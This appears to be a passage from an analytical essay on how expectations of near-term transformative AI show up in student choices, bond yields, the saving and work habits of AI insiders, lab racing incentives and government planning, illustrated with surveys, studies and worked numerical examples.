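### Swiss teenagers and ChatGPT

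Evidence from Switzerland shows more clearly that young people react to a forecast. Many Swiss teenagers train through apprenticeships, which they search for on a national website. *This Time It's Different* (Goller, Gschwendt and Wolter, 2023) reports that searches fell after ChatGPT appeared, especially for occupations that involve a lot of cognitive work and demand strong language skills. According to Swissinfo, interest in office and commercial apprenticeships dropped by 18%, compared with 3% for the manual and routine jobs that experts had thought most at risk from automation.

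This happened within about a year of ChatGPT's release, before many Swiss offices could have replaced their clerks, so the teenagers were probably reacting to what they thought AI would do. Goller told Swissinfo that adolescents don't think it's worth spending three years learning a trade that AI may well take over, which is the reasoning in Ben-Porath's model.

The study measured searches, however, and a teenager who searches for fewer office jobs may still end up in one. It also shows only that the teenagers doubted the future of particular occupations. They kept looking for other apprenticeships, so most evidently still expected some kind of training to be worthwhile.

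### Students who left

Alice Blair enrolled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2023 and left because she feared that AGI would kill her before she could graduate. She told *Forbes* that she expected human extinction in a large majority of scenarios (Landymore, *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone*). She now works as a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and does not plan to return to MIT.

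Blair expects extinction, but she also wants to help prevent it. She had hoped to meet people at MIT who cared about making AI safe, but was disappointed. A student in her position gives up time for safety work to finish a degree, and that work is most valuable if the danger is close.

Nikola Jurković, a Harvard graduate who had been active in the university's AI safety club, made a different argument to *Forbes*, based on the replacement belief. He thought AGI was perhaps four years away and full automation of the economy five or six. If a career will end by 2030, he said, each year at college is "subtracted from your short career". By the break-even figures given earlier, if his timetable is right, starting an ordinary degree in 2025 would be a mistake, but finishing one with a year to go would still be worthwhile.

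Landymore also mentions many students who are dropping out to join AI start-ups, but doesn't say how many. These students may not expect transformative AI soon, since a student who thinks AI will be a large industry for decades has an equally good reason to join early.

The AI researcher Gary Marcus told *Forbes* that AGI was extremely unlikely within five years and that claims to the contrary were marketing hype. His view looks too confident given the Metaculus forecasts in the previous section. But the median Metaculus date is later than Jurković's, and a student who leaves because of his dates is taking a large risk.

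Some reasons to stay in school don't depend on when transformative AI arrives. As AI makes it easier to complete a take-home test or polish an application, employers may find it harder to tell candidates apart and rely more on degrees. A student who leaves for a job that falls through will then compete without a degree. Some universities let students who leave keep their place, which makes leaving much less risky. *Harvard Dropouts Pursue Startups*, an old article by Fox Morone, reported that Harvard counted 682 students as on leave, some of whom had left in the 1970s.

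### Too few to show up in dropout rates

Even at Harvard, departures like Blair's would be hard to see in the statistics. Fox Morone gives a six-year graduation rate of 97.4%, so more than 40 students in each entering class had not graduated after six years. If ten more students in a class left because of AI, the rate would fall by a little over half a percentage point. For students who entered in 2023, as Blair did, that drop would not show until 2029.

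There is no sign nationally that students are leaving college in large numbers. Huntington carriers were only a little more than half as likely as non-carriers to finish college. If a tenth of American students believed in imminent transformative AI strongly enough to respond in the same way, completions would eventually fall by 4% to 5%. That fall should start to appear in enrolment, but enrolment rose slightly in 2026. It fell by 0.7% among 18-year-olds and by 0.8% among students aged 21 to 24, but fewer people of those ages or the after-effects of the pandemic could easily explain such small changes.

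Enrolment totals could hide some departures if new students replaced those who left, so surveys about leaving are useful. These point to causes other than AI. In Gallup's *The State of Higher Education 2026* (2026), 33% of enrolled adults had considered withdrawing in the previous six months. They most often cited emotional stress and mental health, followed by cost. For some, that stress may include dread of AI, since a student worried about extinction could reasonably give that answer.

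Some people also enroll in college because they worry about AI. In Gallup's survey of AI and majors, about one student in seven said that preparing for AI and other new technology was an important reason for enrolling, and 12% said the same about concern over AI's effect on the job market. Interest in college remains high in general, and 58% of American adults without a degree have considered enrolling in the past two years (Gallup (2026)).

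### Does the belief make students work less?

Researchers have not yet measured how study time varies with when students expect transformative AI. They have studied AI tools and worry about jobs, but the tools can reduce effort whatever a student thinks about the future.

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), undergraduates randomly given access to AI learned more than others, and some of the gain lasted a week. They spent as long on the work as the others, probably because there was little else to do in the laboratory. Outside the laboratory, students can use AI to save time. Before AI, even students who cared only about grades had to read and write to earn them, and learned something in the process. The paper argues that students who see college mainly as a way to impress employers now have more reason to let AI do the work.

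A belief that AI will soon replace workers could lead more students to value college for the certificate rather than the knowledge. If AI is going to do the job, the knowledge loses value, but the certificate still helps for as long as employers hire people. These students would stay enrolled but learn less, so enrolment figures would not show the change.

In interviews for *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026), some computing students described pessimism about their careers and doubts that their own effort would make much difference. One said that people used this pessimism to justify relying on AI. Another was worried enough to consider changing major. A Chinese digital media student quoted in *The influencing factors, diversification trends, and motivation-enhancement strategies of learning motivation* said many classmates didn't want to go to class because AI could produce 3D content immediately.

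In *Why Put in This Much Effort?* (2026), nearly all of the programming students interviewed said AI had affected their motivation, and for some, just knowing they could use it was enough. A student who skips an exercise because a chatbot can already do it may have no opinion about whether transformative AI is coming soon.

*The relationship between AI anxiety and academic motivation among university students* surveyed students and found that those more anxious about AI were less motivated, even after adjusting for how long they used AI each day. Struggling students may be more afraid of AI, so this doesn't show that fear reduces effort. *AI anxiety and AI learning intention among Chinese university students* notes that anxiety can also come with greater willingness to improve one's AI skills.

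The type of worry probably explains part of the disagreement. Farooqi, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Job Anxiety in Post-Secondary Computer Science Students Caused by Artificial Intelligence*, describe an earlier study by Wang and colleagues. In that study, students who felt pressure to learn about AI were less motivated, while those who feared that AI would take their jobs were more motivated by outside rewards such as pay and grades.

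Farooqi and colleagues' own research at the University of Toronto fits the second finding. They surveyed 28 computer science students and interviewed 25 of them. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral, the students averaged 4.8 when asked whether AI had led them to learn, or want to learn, more skills in their field. They averaged 3.2 when asked whether they had considered leaving the field or had already left one. Several planned to specialise in AI through graduate school, which adds years of training. In Ben-Porath's model, someone with a short horizon should train less. These students seem to expect specialists to stay valuable for a long time. The sample is tiny, and people who answer a flyer about AI and jobs are likely to be more worried than most.

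### Experiments under way

At least four teams have registered randomised experiments on how beliefs about AI affect students' choices, but none has published results yet.

An earlier experiment on a different topic shows why researchers need to follow students after the survey. *What Jobs Come to Mind?* (Conlon and Patel, 2023) found that American first-year students greatly overestimate how often a subject leads to its most typical job, such as journalism for a journalism major. Correcting this belief changed which majors students intended to take, but the effect on the courses they enrolled in was less certain.

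Chuan and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting to AI*, plan the longest follow-up of students' choices, which is scheduled to run until 2036. They aim to recruit 3,000 undergraduates at a large state university and show half of them an interactive chart that ranks occupations by exposure to AI, along with a chatbot that answers questions about it. The other half will see the same occupations in alphabetical order and talk to a general careers chatbot. The team will link students' answers to university records of courses, majors and graduation, and later to employment data. The team expects to be able to detect effects as small as 0.072 standard deviations, which is between two and three percentage points for an outcome as common as switching major in the Gallup survey (16% of students). Because everyone in the study is already at university, it can show whether the information makes students leave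 but not whether it stops people from applying.

A Danish experiment could show how beliefs about AI affect applications. Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Career Choice*, are emailing more than 100,000 people who are about to finish high school or did so in the past three years. Participants read either that exposure to AI may improve job opportunities or that it may worsen them. Separately, half of them are told the share of tasks that AI can already do on its own in two fields they are considering. The researchers will then ask participants about prospects in 2030 and which field they prefer. Someone choosing between gardening and economics, for instance, may lean towards gardening after learning that it is less exposed than they thought. The team hopes to link the answers to official records of applications and enrolment.

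In *AI Information and High School Students' College Major Choices*, Huang, Mao and Shi (2026) planned to give about 1,500 students in 40 classrooms in China either general advice on choosing a major or material on how AI may change occupations. Everyone in a classroom would get the same material, which makes it harder for students to pass it on to the comparison group. The students would then report their intended majors, job expectations and anxiety about AI, but the registration does not mention following them to university.

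Students in these three experiments receive information about jobs and tasks, so the experiments test whether students switch subject more than how they respond to short timelines. The fourth, *Anticipating AI* (Fossett and colleagues, 2026), may come closest to testing belief in short timelines. It covers beliefs about technological progress and decisions about learning, but the researchers have kept its design private so that participants can't find out what it tests. Data collection was due to end on 30 September 2026.

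## Do bond markets show that savers expect transformative AI?

Economists have searched bond markets for signs that people expect transformative AI because interest rates change every working day and reflect the choices of everyone who lends or borrows, including pension funds and governments. Surveys and enrolment figures cover only the people who respond or enrol. In the simplest models, expecting transformative AI should push long-term interest rates far above their present level. Rates have risen since 2022, but by much less than that, and they have tended to fall around the release of new AI models.

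### How an interest rate adds up everyone's saving

A government bond is a loan that investors can sell to one another. Suppose a bond will pay $100 in one year. Investors who buy it today for $97 earn about 3%, which is the bond's yield. If many people decide to spend instead of saving, fewer will want the bond. Its price might drop to $91, which would raise the yield to about 10%. Some bonds make payments that rise with consumer prices, and their yields show the real interest rate directly.

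The personal saving rule given earlier took the interest rate as fixed and worked out how fast one person's spending should grow. For a whole economy the reasoning runs the other way. People can't all spend next decade's output today, so the interest rate has to move until they are content to spend roughly what the economy can supply. Solving the rule for the interest rate, and allowing for uncertainty, gives

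r = ρ + δ + θg − ½θ(θ+1)σ²

As before, r is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience, δ is the yearly chance that the world ends, and θ is the dislike of uneven spending. The new terms are g, the expected yearly growth of spending, and σ, the uncertainty in that growth (its standard deviation).

Suppose ρ is 1%, θ is 1, and there is no extinction risk or uncertainty. If spending grows by 2% a year, the real rate is 3%. If everyone were sure that AI would raise growth to 30%, they would want to borrow against their future income, and the rate would have to rise to 31%. Extinction risk also raises the rate, because it gives people less reason to save. With growth at 2%, a 50% chance of extinction within ten years, or about 7% a year, increases the rate from 3% to 10%.

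Uncertainty about growth lowers the interest rate, because people save as a precaution. If θ is 2 and σ rises from 2 to 10 percentage points, the rate falls by about 2.9 points, which would cancel the effect of a rise in expected growth of about 1.4 points.

### The case that investors do not expect it

In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish published an essay that used this reasoning to test whether investors expected transformative AI soon. Rates were low at the time. The yield on 30-year inflation-linked American bonds had ended 2022 at 1.6%, and in autumn 2021 Britain had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond with a yield of −2.4%. Someone who held the British bond to maturity would get back only about 30% of the purchasing power they had paid.

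The essay estimated what the 30-year rate would be if investors took AI forecasts seriously. In its model, transformative AI has a 15% chance of killing everyone once it arrives, and otherwise raises growth to 30% a year. Without it, growth stays at 1.8% and the real rate is 2.8%.

| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
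| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 | about 3 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 |

The chance of extinction makes little difference to these results. With a 45% chance of transformative AI by 2043, the model gives a real rate of 5.8% if AI is certain to be safe and 6.3% if it is certain to kill everyone. We therefore could not infer which outcome investors expected, even from a high yield.

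Chow and colleagues concluded that either investors were right and transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years, or investors were badly wrong. If they were wrong, anyone who expected transformative AI soon could profit by betting that interest rates would rise, or could borrow cheaply and spend the money now. Chow and colleagues leaned towards the first possibility, because mispricing bonds on that scale would leave roughly $1 trillion for sharper investors to collect.

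The argument depends on faster growth raising interest rates. In a later paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), Chow and colleagues found that higher real yields in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada were followed by faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. Surveys of professional forecasters in 89 countries supported the same link. The paper's June 2026 version still finds this link, although earlier studies, many of which used short-term rates, had found a weak or even negative one. None of this evidence includes growth near 30%.

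The 2023 paper also describes cases in which growth would not raise interest rates. If people care only about how their spending compares with their neighbours', getting rich together gives them no reason to save less. New products could also keep people saving. A woman who expects AI to produce an expensive drug that adds 20 healthy years to her life has a good reason to save, however rich she expects to be.

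Halperin restated the argument in March 2026, when the 30-year real rate was 2.75% (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026). He thought yields were still far too low for investors to be expecting 30% growth within 20 years or so. But he said it would be hard to tell from yields whether investors expected 5% growth, which he considered astounding for a country used to 2% or 3%.

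### Why yields have risen

Real yields have risen further since then. The US 30-year real yield passed 3% in August 2026, close to its highest since 2008, according to the Chinese finance site 金融界's *AI基建债券“吸金黑洞”推升实际收益率* (2026). The 10-year real yield was 2.91% on 2 December, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026).

The 30-year yield is about 1.4 percentage points higher than at the end of 2022. If AI beliefs explained all of that rise, the essay's model would imply a 20% to 45% chance of transformative AI by 2043. The rise is far short of the 6.5 points that would correspond to a 50% chance by 2032.

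AI beliefs probably explain only a small part of the recent rise in long-term yields. In The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026), strategists at the bank ING attribute about a fifth of the rise to AI, mostly because investors expect faster growth. Even if yields had risen by a full point, a fifth would be only 0.2 points, less than half of what the essay's model gives for a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2043.

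ING considers inflation and government deficits the main causes of the rise in yields. *Why Treasury yields are ripping higher* (Phillips, 2026) also points to fear of inflation, but other evidence suggests that inflation played a small part. Chinn (2026) found in *Is It Real?* that most of the rise in 10-year yields since February was in real yields. *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes three models in which much of the year's rise comes from investors expecting higher short-term rates.

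AI can also raise yields without changing how anyone saves. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies sold nearly $220 billion of bonds in the first seven and a half months of 2026, about twice as much as in all of 2025. Investors want a higher return to buy so many bonds. A company may borrow to build data centres because it expects ten good years of sales, even if its directors don't believe that AI will transform the economy. The rise in yields is therefore weak evidence that savers expect transformative AI soon.

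### Yields around the release of new models

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, avoided some of these problems by studying how yields moved around particular dates. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. If investors learned something about the future of AI from a release, yields should have moved at about that time.

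Bond yields fell around AI model releases, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks afterward. The fall began 10 to 15 trading days before a release, perhaps because outside experts had early access to some of the models.

Andrews and Farboodi then sorted the releases by what they seemed to show about the speed of progress, using the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of general AI. The forecast moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around 13. Yields fell clearly only around those 17.

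Many other things move bond yields, so the economists checked how often chance would produce changes this large. One test compared the real release dates with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. A second kept the release dates but shifted the yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. This test needs a lot of later data, so it covers only releases up to early July 2025. The table gives the probability of seeing changes at least this large if releases had no effect on yields, after correcting for the number of bonds tested.

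| Releases | Test | 15 trading days before and after | 30 trading days before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Random dates | 4% | 13% |
| All | Shifted yields | 8% | 15% |
| Forecast moved earlier | Random dates | 1% | 4% |
| Forecast moved earlier | Shifted yields | 3% | 12% |
| Forecast moved later | Random dates | 98% | 74% |
| Forecast moved later | Shifted yields | 100% | 100% |

A third test ranked the releases by how far the forecast moved and by how far yields moved. In the shorter period, the rankings matched much more closely than chance would explain, and yields tended to fall more when the forecast came forward more. In the longer period, the match was no better than chance.

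The result changed little when the economists left out any one release, or when they adjusted for economic news and stock-market volatility, but it was no longer statistically significant when they left out certain sets of two or three releases. More than half of the dates are in 2025, so many of the periods overlap. There is good evidence that yields fell around releases that looked like faster progress, but it comes from a small sample and is much stronger over six weeks than over twelve.

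### What a falling yield could mean

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), the blog Marginal Revolution reprinted the summary of the first version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper and answered the question "No". That is the natural reading of the formula, in which a lower rate means that investors expect slower growth or less risk of extinction. Andrews and Farboodi now argue almost the opposite, because investors would have no reason to reprice government bonds after a chatbot's release unless they thought AI might affect the whole economy.

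Taken literally, the formula gives implausible results. With θ at 2, the average release would have lowered either expected yearly growth by 0.049 percentage points or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. An extreme outcome means extinction or such plenty that money no longer matters. Over 30 releases, the drop in that chance would total 2.9 points. Investors in 2022 would therefore have had to put the yearly chance at 2.9% or more, about one in four per decade, which is hard to reconcile with that year's low yields. It is no more plausible that three years of rapid AI progress led them to expect growth 1.5 points slower.

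Andrews and Farboodi also checked whether bond prices had moved only because investors had become less afraid that money would be worthless. Ordinary and inflation-linked bonds would both be useless after human extinction, so a change in that risk alone should move their prices by the same proportion. Ordinary long-term bonds gained more than inflation-linked ones, so something else must have changed as well, possibly expected inflation.

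Another explanation drops the assumption that one typical saver can represent everyone. *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (Maresca, 2026) models an economy in which AI automates most human labour and people benefit unequally. Growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero, and the extra return on shares over safe bonds rises from 6% to more than 20%.

Safe interest rates can be very low during a boom if the people who buy safe bonds are workers who expect to become poorer. In a simplified example, shareholders and workers each do half of an economy's spending. Over a year, shareholders' spending rises by 24% and workers' falls by 2%, so total spending grows by 11%. With ρ at 1% and θ at 1, and ignoring uncertainty, a typical saver whose spending grew by 11% would want a real rate of 12%, but the workers would hold bonds at any rate above −1%. These workers hold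 the replacement belief, and like the woman who feared losing her wages, they save more because of it.

Chow and colleagues anticipated this objection in 2023, arguing that prices roughly reflect investors' views weighted by wealth, so even if only a small elite became very rich, its wish to spend early would dominate. The disagreement depends on whether shareholders can borrow against future gains. If they can, they will bid up the interest rate. If lenders refuse, or the gains are too uncertain for shareholders to risk the debt, cautious workers will have more influence on the rate. Maresca's own 2025 model of a wealth race gives the opposite result to the 2026 model, with one-year rates of 10% to 16%, according to the newsletter Blockworks.

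Ricardo Caballero offers a different reason for the fall in yields that Andrews and Farboodi describe. In his 2026 model, an AI boom enriches people who are already wealthy, and wealthy people save a larger share of what they gain. Suppose the boom is worth $100 billion. Households that save half of any gain would save $50 billion of it, while households that save a tenth would save only $10 billion. The extra saving pushes interest rates down, which supports high share prices and more investment in AI. Unlike Maresca's model, this one doesn't require anyone to expect to become poorer.

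Both explanations would be more convincing if shareholders had visibly gained from the releases. Andrews and Farboodi found that the S&P 500 index and the shares of Nvidia, which makes chips for several AI companies, mostly moved no differently around release dates than at other times. Share prices fluctuate so much that the study could have missed a modest gain.

The economists Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron proposed in 2026 that AI progress might also make American government debt look safer, since faster growth would bring in more tax. But the price of insurance against an American default showed no clear pattern around the releases, which counts against their idea. The investment firm PIMCO estimates that about half of the fall in long-term yields came from a lower term premium, the extra return investors want for locking up their money for years. If so, only the other half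 could reflect a change in the interest rates investors expect.

None of these theories explains why yields did not rise when a release disappointed forecasters. Andrews and Farboodi suspect that even these releases were mildly good news about AI in general. Around the 13 disappointing releases, the Metaculus probability of human-level AI before 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 points, compared with 1.3 points around the others.

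Ownership may also matter. Daniel Björkegren, building on the first version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper, compared closed models, which a company keeps on its own computers, with open ones, which anyone can download and run. He found that yields fell around closed releases and rose around open ones. This may be because closed models concentrate profits in a few companies, as in Caballero's and Maresca's economic models, while open models spread the gains more widely. But Andrews and Farboodi's results were similar after they added Meta and DeepSeek, whose main models were open in this period, so the difference needs more testing.

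### Would anyone borrow because they expect doom?

Extinction risk raises interest rates only if people act on it. Chow and colleagues give the example of someone who thinks humanity has a 50% chance of being extinct next year and can borrow at no interest. If he borrows $10, he will repay only $5 on average, because there is a 50% chance that nobody will be left to collect. Leaving aside any wish for steady spending, he should keep borrowing until the interest rate reaches 100%.

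Critics of the essay doubted that people behave like this. A person who fears the worst may plan only for the future in which she survives, because only then will her choices matter to her. In that future she will have to repay the loan. The life-cycle model already counts that repayment, so the criticism is that most people give it far more weight than the model does. The earlier evidence partly supports the critics. Slemrod's studies linked fear of nuclear war to somewhat lower saving, but people made drastic changes mainly when they were almost certain of their fate, as Camping's followers were.

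Professional investors have little reason to act on a fear of extinction either. A fund manager who sells long-term bonds because she expects AI to kill everyone may lose her job if nothing happens, and if she is right, she will have no time to spend her profits. She gains only if other investors come to share her fear while there is still time to trade. The essay accepts that extinction could come suddenly, before prices adjust.

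### What yields can reveal about beliefs

Bond yields are most informative about beliefs that investors hold widely and confidently. If most of the money in the bond market belonged to people who expected growth of 30% a year by the early 2030s, and expected to share in it, real yields of about 3% would be very hard to explain. Yields are much less informative about other beliefs, because those beliefs push yields in different directions.

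| What investors expect | Effect on real yields |
|---|---|
| Extinction | Up, if people act on it |
| Abundance that everyone shares | Up |
| A race to own capital before AI replaces workers | Up |
| Lost wages, with workers buying safe bonds | Down |
| Gains that go mainly to wealthy savers | Down |
| Much more uncertainty about growth | Down |

A yield that hardly moves could mean that investors aren't thinking about transformative AI, or that some fear losing their wages while others look forward to abundance. Yields can't confirm that investors expect AI to replace workers either, because models differ on whether that belief would raise or lower yields.

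Small groups of believers are even harder to detect. Suppose people who own 2% of all wealth see a 7% yearly chance of extinction, everyone else sees none, and the interest rate reflects the wealth-weighted average of these beliefs. The rate would then rise by about 0.14 percentage points. The 10-year real yield rose by about twice that much, from 2.63% to 2.92%, between 6 and 16 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026).

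## How could short timelines distort the work of AI researchers and policymakers?

Relatively few people build the most capable AI systems or write the rules for them, so if short timelines distort their choices, everyone else may bear the consequences. By contrast, a few believers among millions of savers hardly move bond prices. Most of the evidence comes from individual cases, which show what some people have done because they believed in short timelines but not how many others do the same.

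### Cases from the industry

Gioino reports that Nate Soares, who has put nothing into his retirement account for about ten years, said on a podcast in October 2026 that he saw a better than even chance "that we don't have a decade". He opened the account at Google, which he left in 2014, so changing jobs may have made it easier to stop paying in. He still works, because he doesn't think extinction is inevitable and says he does everything he can to prevent it. In the theory set out earlier, someone who hopes to change the outcome has a reason to work hard even if he sees no reason to save.

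In Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said he avoided his retirement account because he wanted money he could reach quickly after an AI-enabled war or some other disaster. Someone who thinks this way may save as much as anyone else but keep the money in cash or shares.

*No one in my org puts money in their pension*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a 2022 meeting with an alignment researcher, someone who tries to make AI do what its makers intend. He said that nobody at his workplace paid more than the minimum into a pension. The story is second-hand, and some readers replied that they were still saving. One pointed out that Americans can withdraw money from retirement accounts in an emergency if they pay the tax, so Hendrycks's worry is a weaker reason to avoid these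 accounts than it seems.

Elon Musk, who expects abundance, has advised against saving several times since late 2025. In December 2025 he said that a "universal high income" would make savings unnecessary, according to InternetUA's *Маск закликав не накопичувати гроші на старість* (2026). In January he told people not to worry about saving for a retirement 10 or 20 years away. By October he was calling saving money "pointless", according to Landymore's *Elon Musk, Who is Hoarding Nearly a Trillion Dollars, Says Saving Money* (2026).

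Musk would hardly notice if he were wrong that saving is pointless, since International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk, Worth $868.5b, Claims Saving Money Is 'Pointless' in AI Future* (2026) puts his wealth at $868.5 billion. Seven financial and technology experts quoted there tell workers to keep planning for retirement. Many people who hear his advice have little saved. Fortune (2026) cites a Federal Reserve survey in which fewer than half of Americans could cover a $2,000 expense from savings. Varghese also asks which country would pay the universal income of someone who works in the United Arab Emirates and retires abroad.

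Others in Silicon Valley save and work harder because they fear a "permanent underclass". According to *硅谷流传出一个恐怖概念* (格隆, 2026), Americans first used the phrase in the 1960s for factory workers left behind by automation. It now means a future in which AI does all the work, the rich earn money from superintelligent machines, the rest live on welfare, and nobody can change their place in society.

The article summarises a New York Times essay by Jasmine Sun, who interviewed engineers, AI researchers and founders. They voiced much more extreme fears about jobs in private than when she was recording, so public statements may understate how common the fear is. 格隆 doubts that today's elite would be safe. If AI also destroyed the value of their companies, the shares people are working so hard to buy would not protect them.

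In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said he was leaving the AI industry, accusing both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", as Stanciuc reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first large stage of training a model. He did not call the companies' safety work fake, but thought it too weak for the pressure it was under.

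Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Coxon resigned, but Hubinger stayed despite having similar fears. Soares had advised Coxon to consider organising his co-workers instead of resigning, but later said he was glad Coxon had ignored him.

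### Long hours and strain

No published survey appears to ask AI staff both when they expect transformative AI and how much they save and work. The evidence on working hours comes only from interviews. A former OpenAI employee told the BBC about working at least 70 hours a week, including weekend shifts, according to IT之家's *科技领袖宣称AI将带来四天工作制，然而员工每周还要工作90小时* (2026). In TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs* (2026), some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic describe weeks-long pushes of more than 90 hours a week.

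These hours need not reflect a belief about the future. The former OpenAI employee also described harsh performance reviews and sudden dismissals, which would make most people work long hours. At another AI start-up, the same person worked 50 to 60 hours a week outside busy periods, so the employer clearly affected the hours.

The most relevant survey covers strain among people who work on existential risk, animal welfare and similar causes. Spencer Greenberg, founder of the website Clearer Thinking, discussed his team's survey with Rodriguez in June 2026. Each question got between 60 and 110 answers. 80,000 Hours reports that 68% of respondents had trouble switching off after work, 59% had some experience of burnout, and 45% had at least considered cutting back or leaving. Few seemed to have clinical depression or an anxiety disorder, but 52% said that psychological challenges hurt their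 effectiveness at least moderately.

With 80 answers, chance alone could move the 52% by about 11 points in either direction. People under strain may also have been more likely to reply. More importantly, the survey did not separate people with short timelines from the rest, and someone who works on animal welfare may have no deadline in mind. The strain could instead come from the moral weight of the work, or from the insecurity and competition found in many jobs for ambitious young people.

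### Slow projects, newcomers and rest

A researcher might have to choose between spending three months testing today's models for dangerous behaviour and four years studying how models come to have goals. If she is sure that transformative AI will arrive in three years, only the first project makes sense. If three years is her median estimate and the range of plausible dates is wide, the longer study still has a fair chance of finishing in time. A field that treated the median as a deadline would produce many tests but train few people who understand what those tests measure.

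Training newcomers also takes time from urgent work. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety*, an August 2026 forum post, describes a summer among AI safety organisations in California, where several newcomers met with unclear expectations and poor communication from senior colleagues. The writer noticed that some people were excellent in an emergency but much less reliable at ordinary follow-through, and suspects that a field built around very high stakes rewards the first skill more.

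Neglecting to train newcomers is probably a mistake even for people with short timelines. Suppose that training a newcomer takes half of a senior researcher's time for a year, after which the newcomer does half as much useful work as the senior. Even if the work is certain to be pointless five years from now, the newcomer will contribute two years' worth of senior work, and the training will have taken only half a year's worth. Training uses more senior time than it yields only if the deadline is less than two years away or the newcomer leaves within a year of finishing. Someone who burns out and leaves after six months has made up for only half of the time spent on training. Training would also be less worthwhile if AI could soon do most of what a junior researcher does.

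One newcomer described in the post arrived well connected and fairly sure about moving into AI safety, but burned out quickly and returned to a more conventional path. Workload alone did not seem to explain the burnout. Colleagues discussed AI over lunch, and housemates did so at home. A senior programme manager suggested to the writer that burnout can be high even among people who don't work the longest hours, because the moral stakes make it hard to stop thinking about the work. The writer accepts that the same may happen in other high-pressure fields.

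Therapists who treat people in this field told Rodriguez that their clients live in a constant low-level state of emergency and compulsively check the news. Greenberg compares this to an athlete who trains at full effort every day and gets injured. He and Rodriguez also suspect that some of the overwork comes from wanting colleagues to admire how hard they work. That motive doesn't depend on when AI arrives, so longer timelines would not remove it.

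### When urgency is right

Researchers with short timelines have a good reply to much of this. If Soares is right that humanity probably has less than a decade, a ten-year research plan will more likely than not finish too late, and insisting on one would be a mistake. By Todd's scoring, AI progress has also beaten most forecasts over the past 18 months. A researcher who moved from a slow project to a quick one in 2025 may have read the evidence better than her critics.

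The reply supports choosing quick projects, provided the researcher has also considered later arrival dates. It does much less to justify working to exhaustion or neglecting newcomers, since both can reduce the useful work done within even a few years. It also doesn't settle whether a company should move faster because its rivals might.

### Racing a rival who seems close

Coxon said that researchers who see the hazards carry on because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop. This belief can make everyone less safe.

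Suppose a company can release a powerful model now, with a 10% chance of disaster, or test it for six months and cut the chance to 4%. If a less careful rival releases a similar model first, the chance of disaster is 15%. Suppose also that only the first release affects the risk. If the company thinks there is a 20% chance that the rival will release its model within the six months, waiting carries a risk of about 6%, so it should wait. If it thinks the chance is 80%, waiting carries a risk of nearly 13%, so it should release now. Releasing now becomes the safer choice once the company puts the chance above about 55%.

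The rival can make the same calculation. If each company thinks the other is close and careless, both release at once, and the world faces a 10% risk instead of a possible 4%. Exaggerating how close the rival is has the same effect as the rival being close. Each early release also makes the other company's fear look justified.

The race also depends on distrust. If each company were sure the other would also test for six months, the risk from waiting would be 4% however close they were. Industry leaders have called for a coordinated slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). The newspaper also reports that Anthropic has dropped its pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks. That fits a race in which no company wants to stop alone, although a company could drop such a pledge for other reasons.

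In January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would bring some releases forward in response to an "impressive model" from the Chinese company DeepSeek, Fortune (2025) reported. But companies race for customers even when nobody expects the world to change, so short timelines can add to the pressure to release sooner without being its main source.

### Two programmes and one date

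Officials also choose between quick and slow projects, and their choices may last longer. Suppose a government can afford one of two programmes to reduce the dangers of AI. Training specialist inspectors would take eight years and be worth 300. Setting up an emergency response team would take two years and be worth 120. Either programme is worthless if transformative AI arrives before it is ready.

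If the hazard rate is constant and the median arrival is five years away, the chance that transformative AI has not yet arrived halves every five years, so it is about 76% after two years and 33% after eight. The quick programme is therefore worth 76% of 120, or about 91, and the slow one 33% of 300, or about 99.

Suppose an official treats the median as a fixed date and plans for arrival in year five. The quick programme then appears to be worth its full 120 and the slow one nothing, so the official drops the slow one. Planning for a single date causes this error, because under the official's own forecast, the slow programme has a one-in-three chance of being ready in time.

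| Forecast | Slow programme | Quick programme |
|---|---|---|
| Steady hazard, median 3 years | 47 | 76 |
| Steady hazard, median 5 years | 99 | 91 |
| Steady hazard, median 7 years | 136 | 98 |
| Steady hazard, median 10 years | 172 | 104 |
| Certain arrival in year 5 | 0 | 120 |

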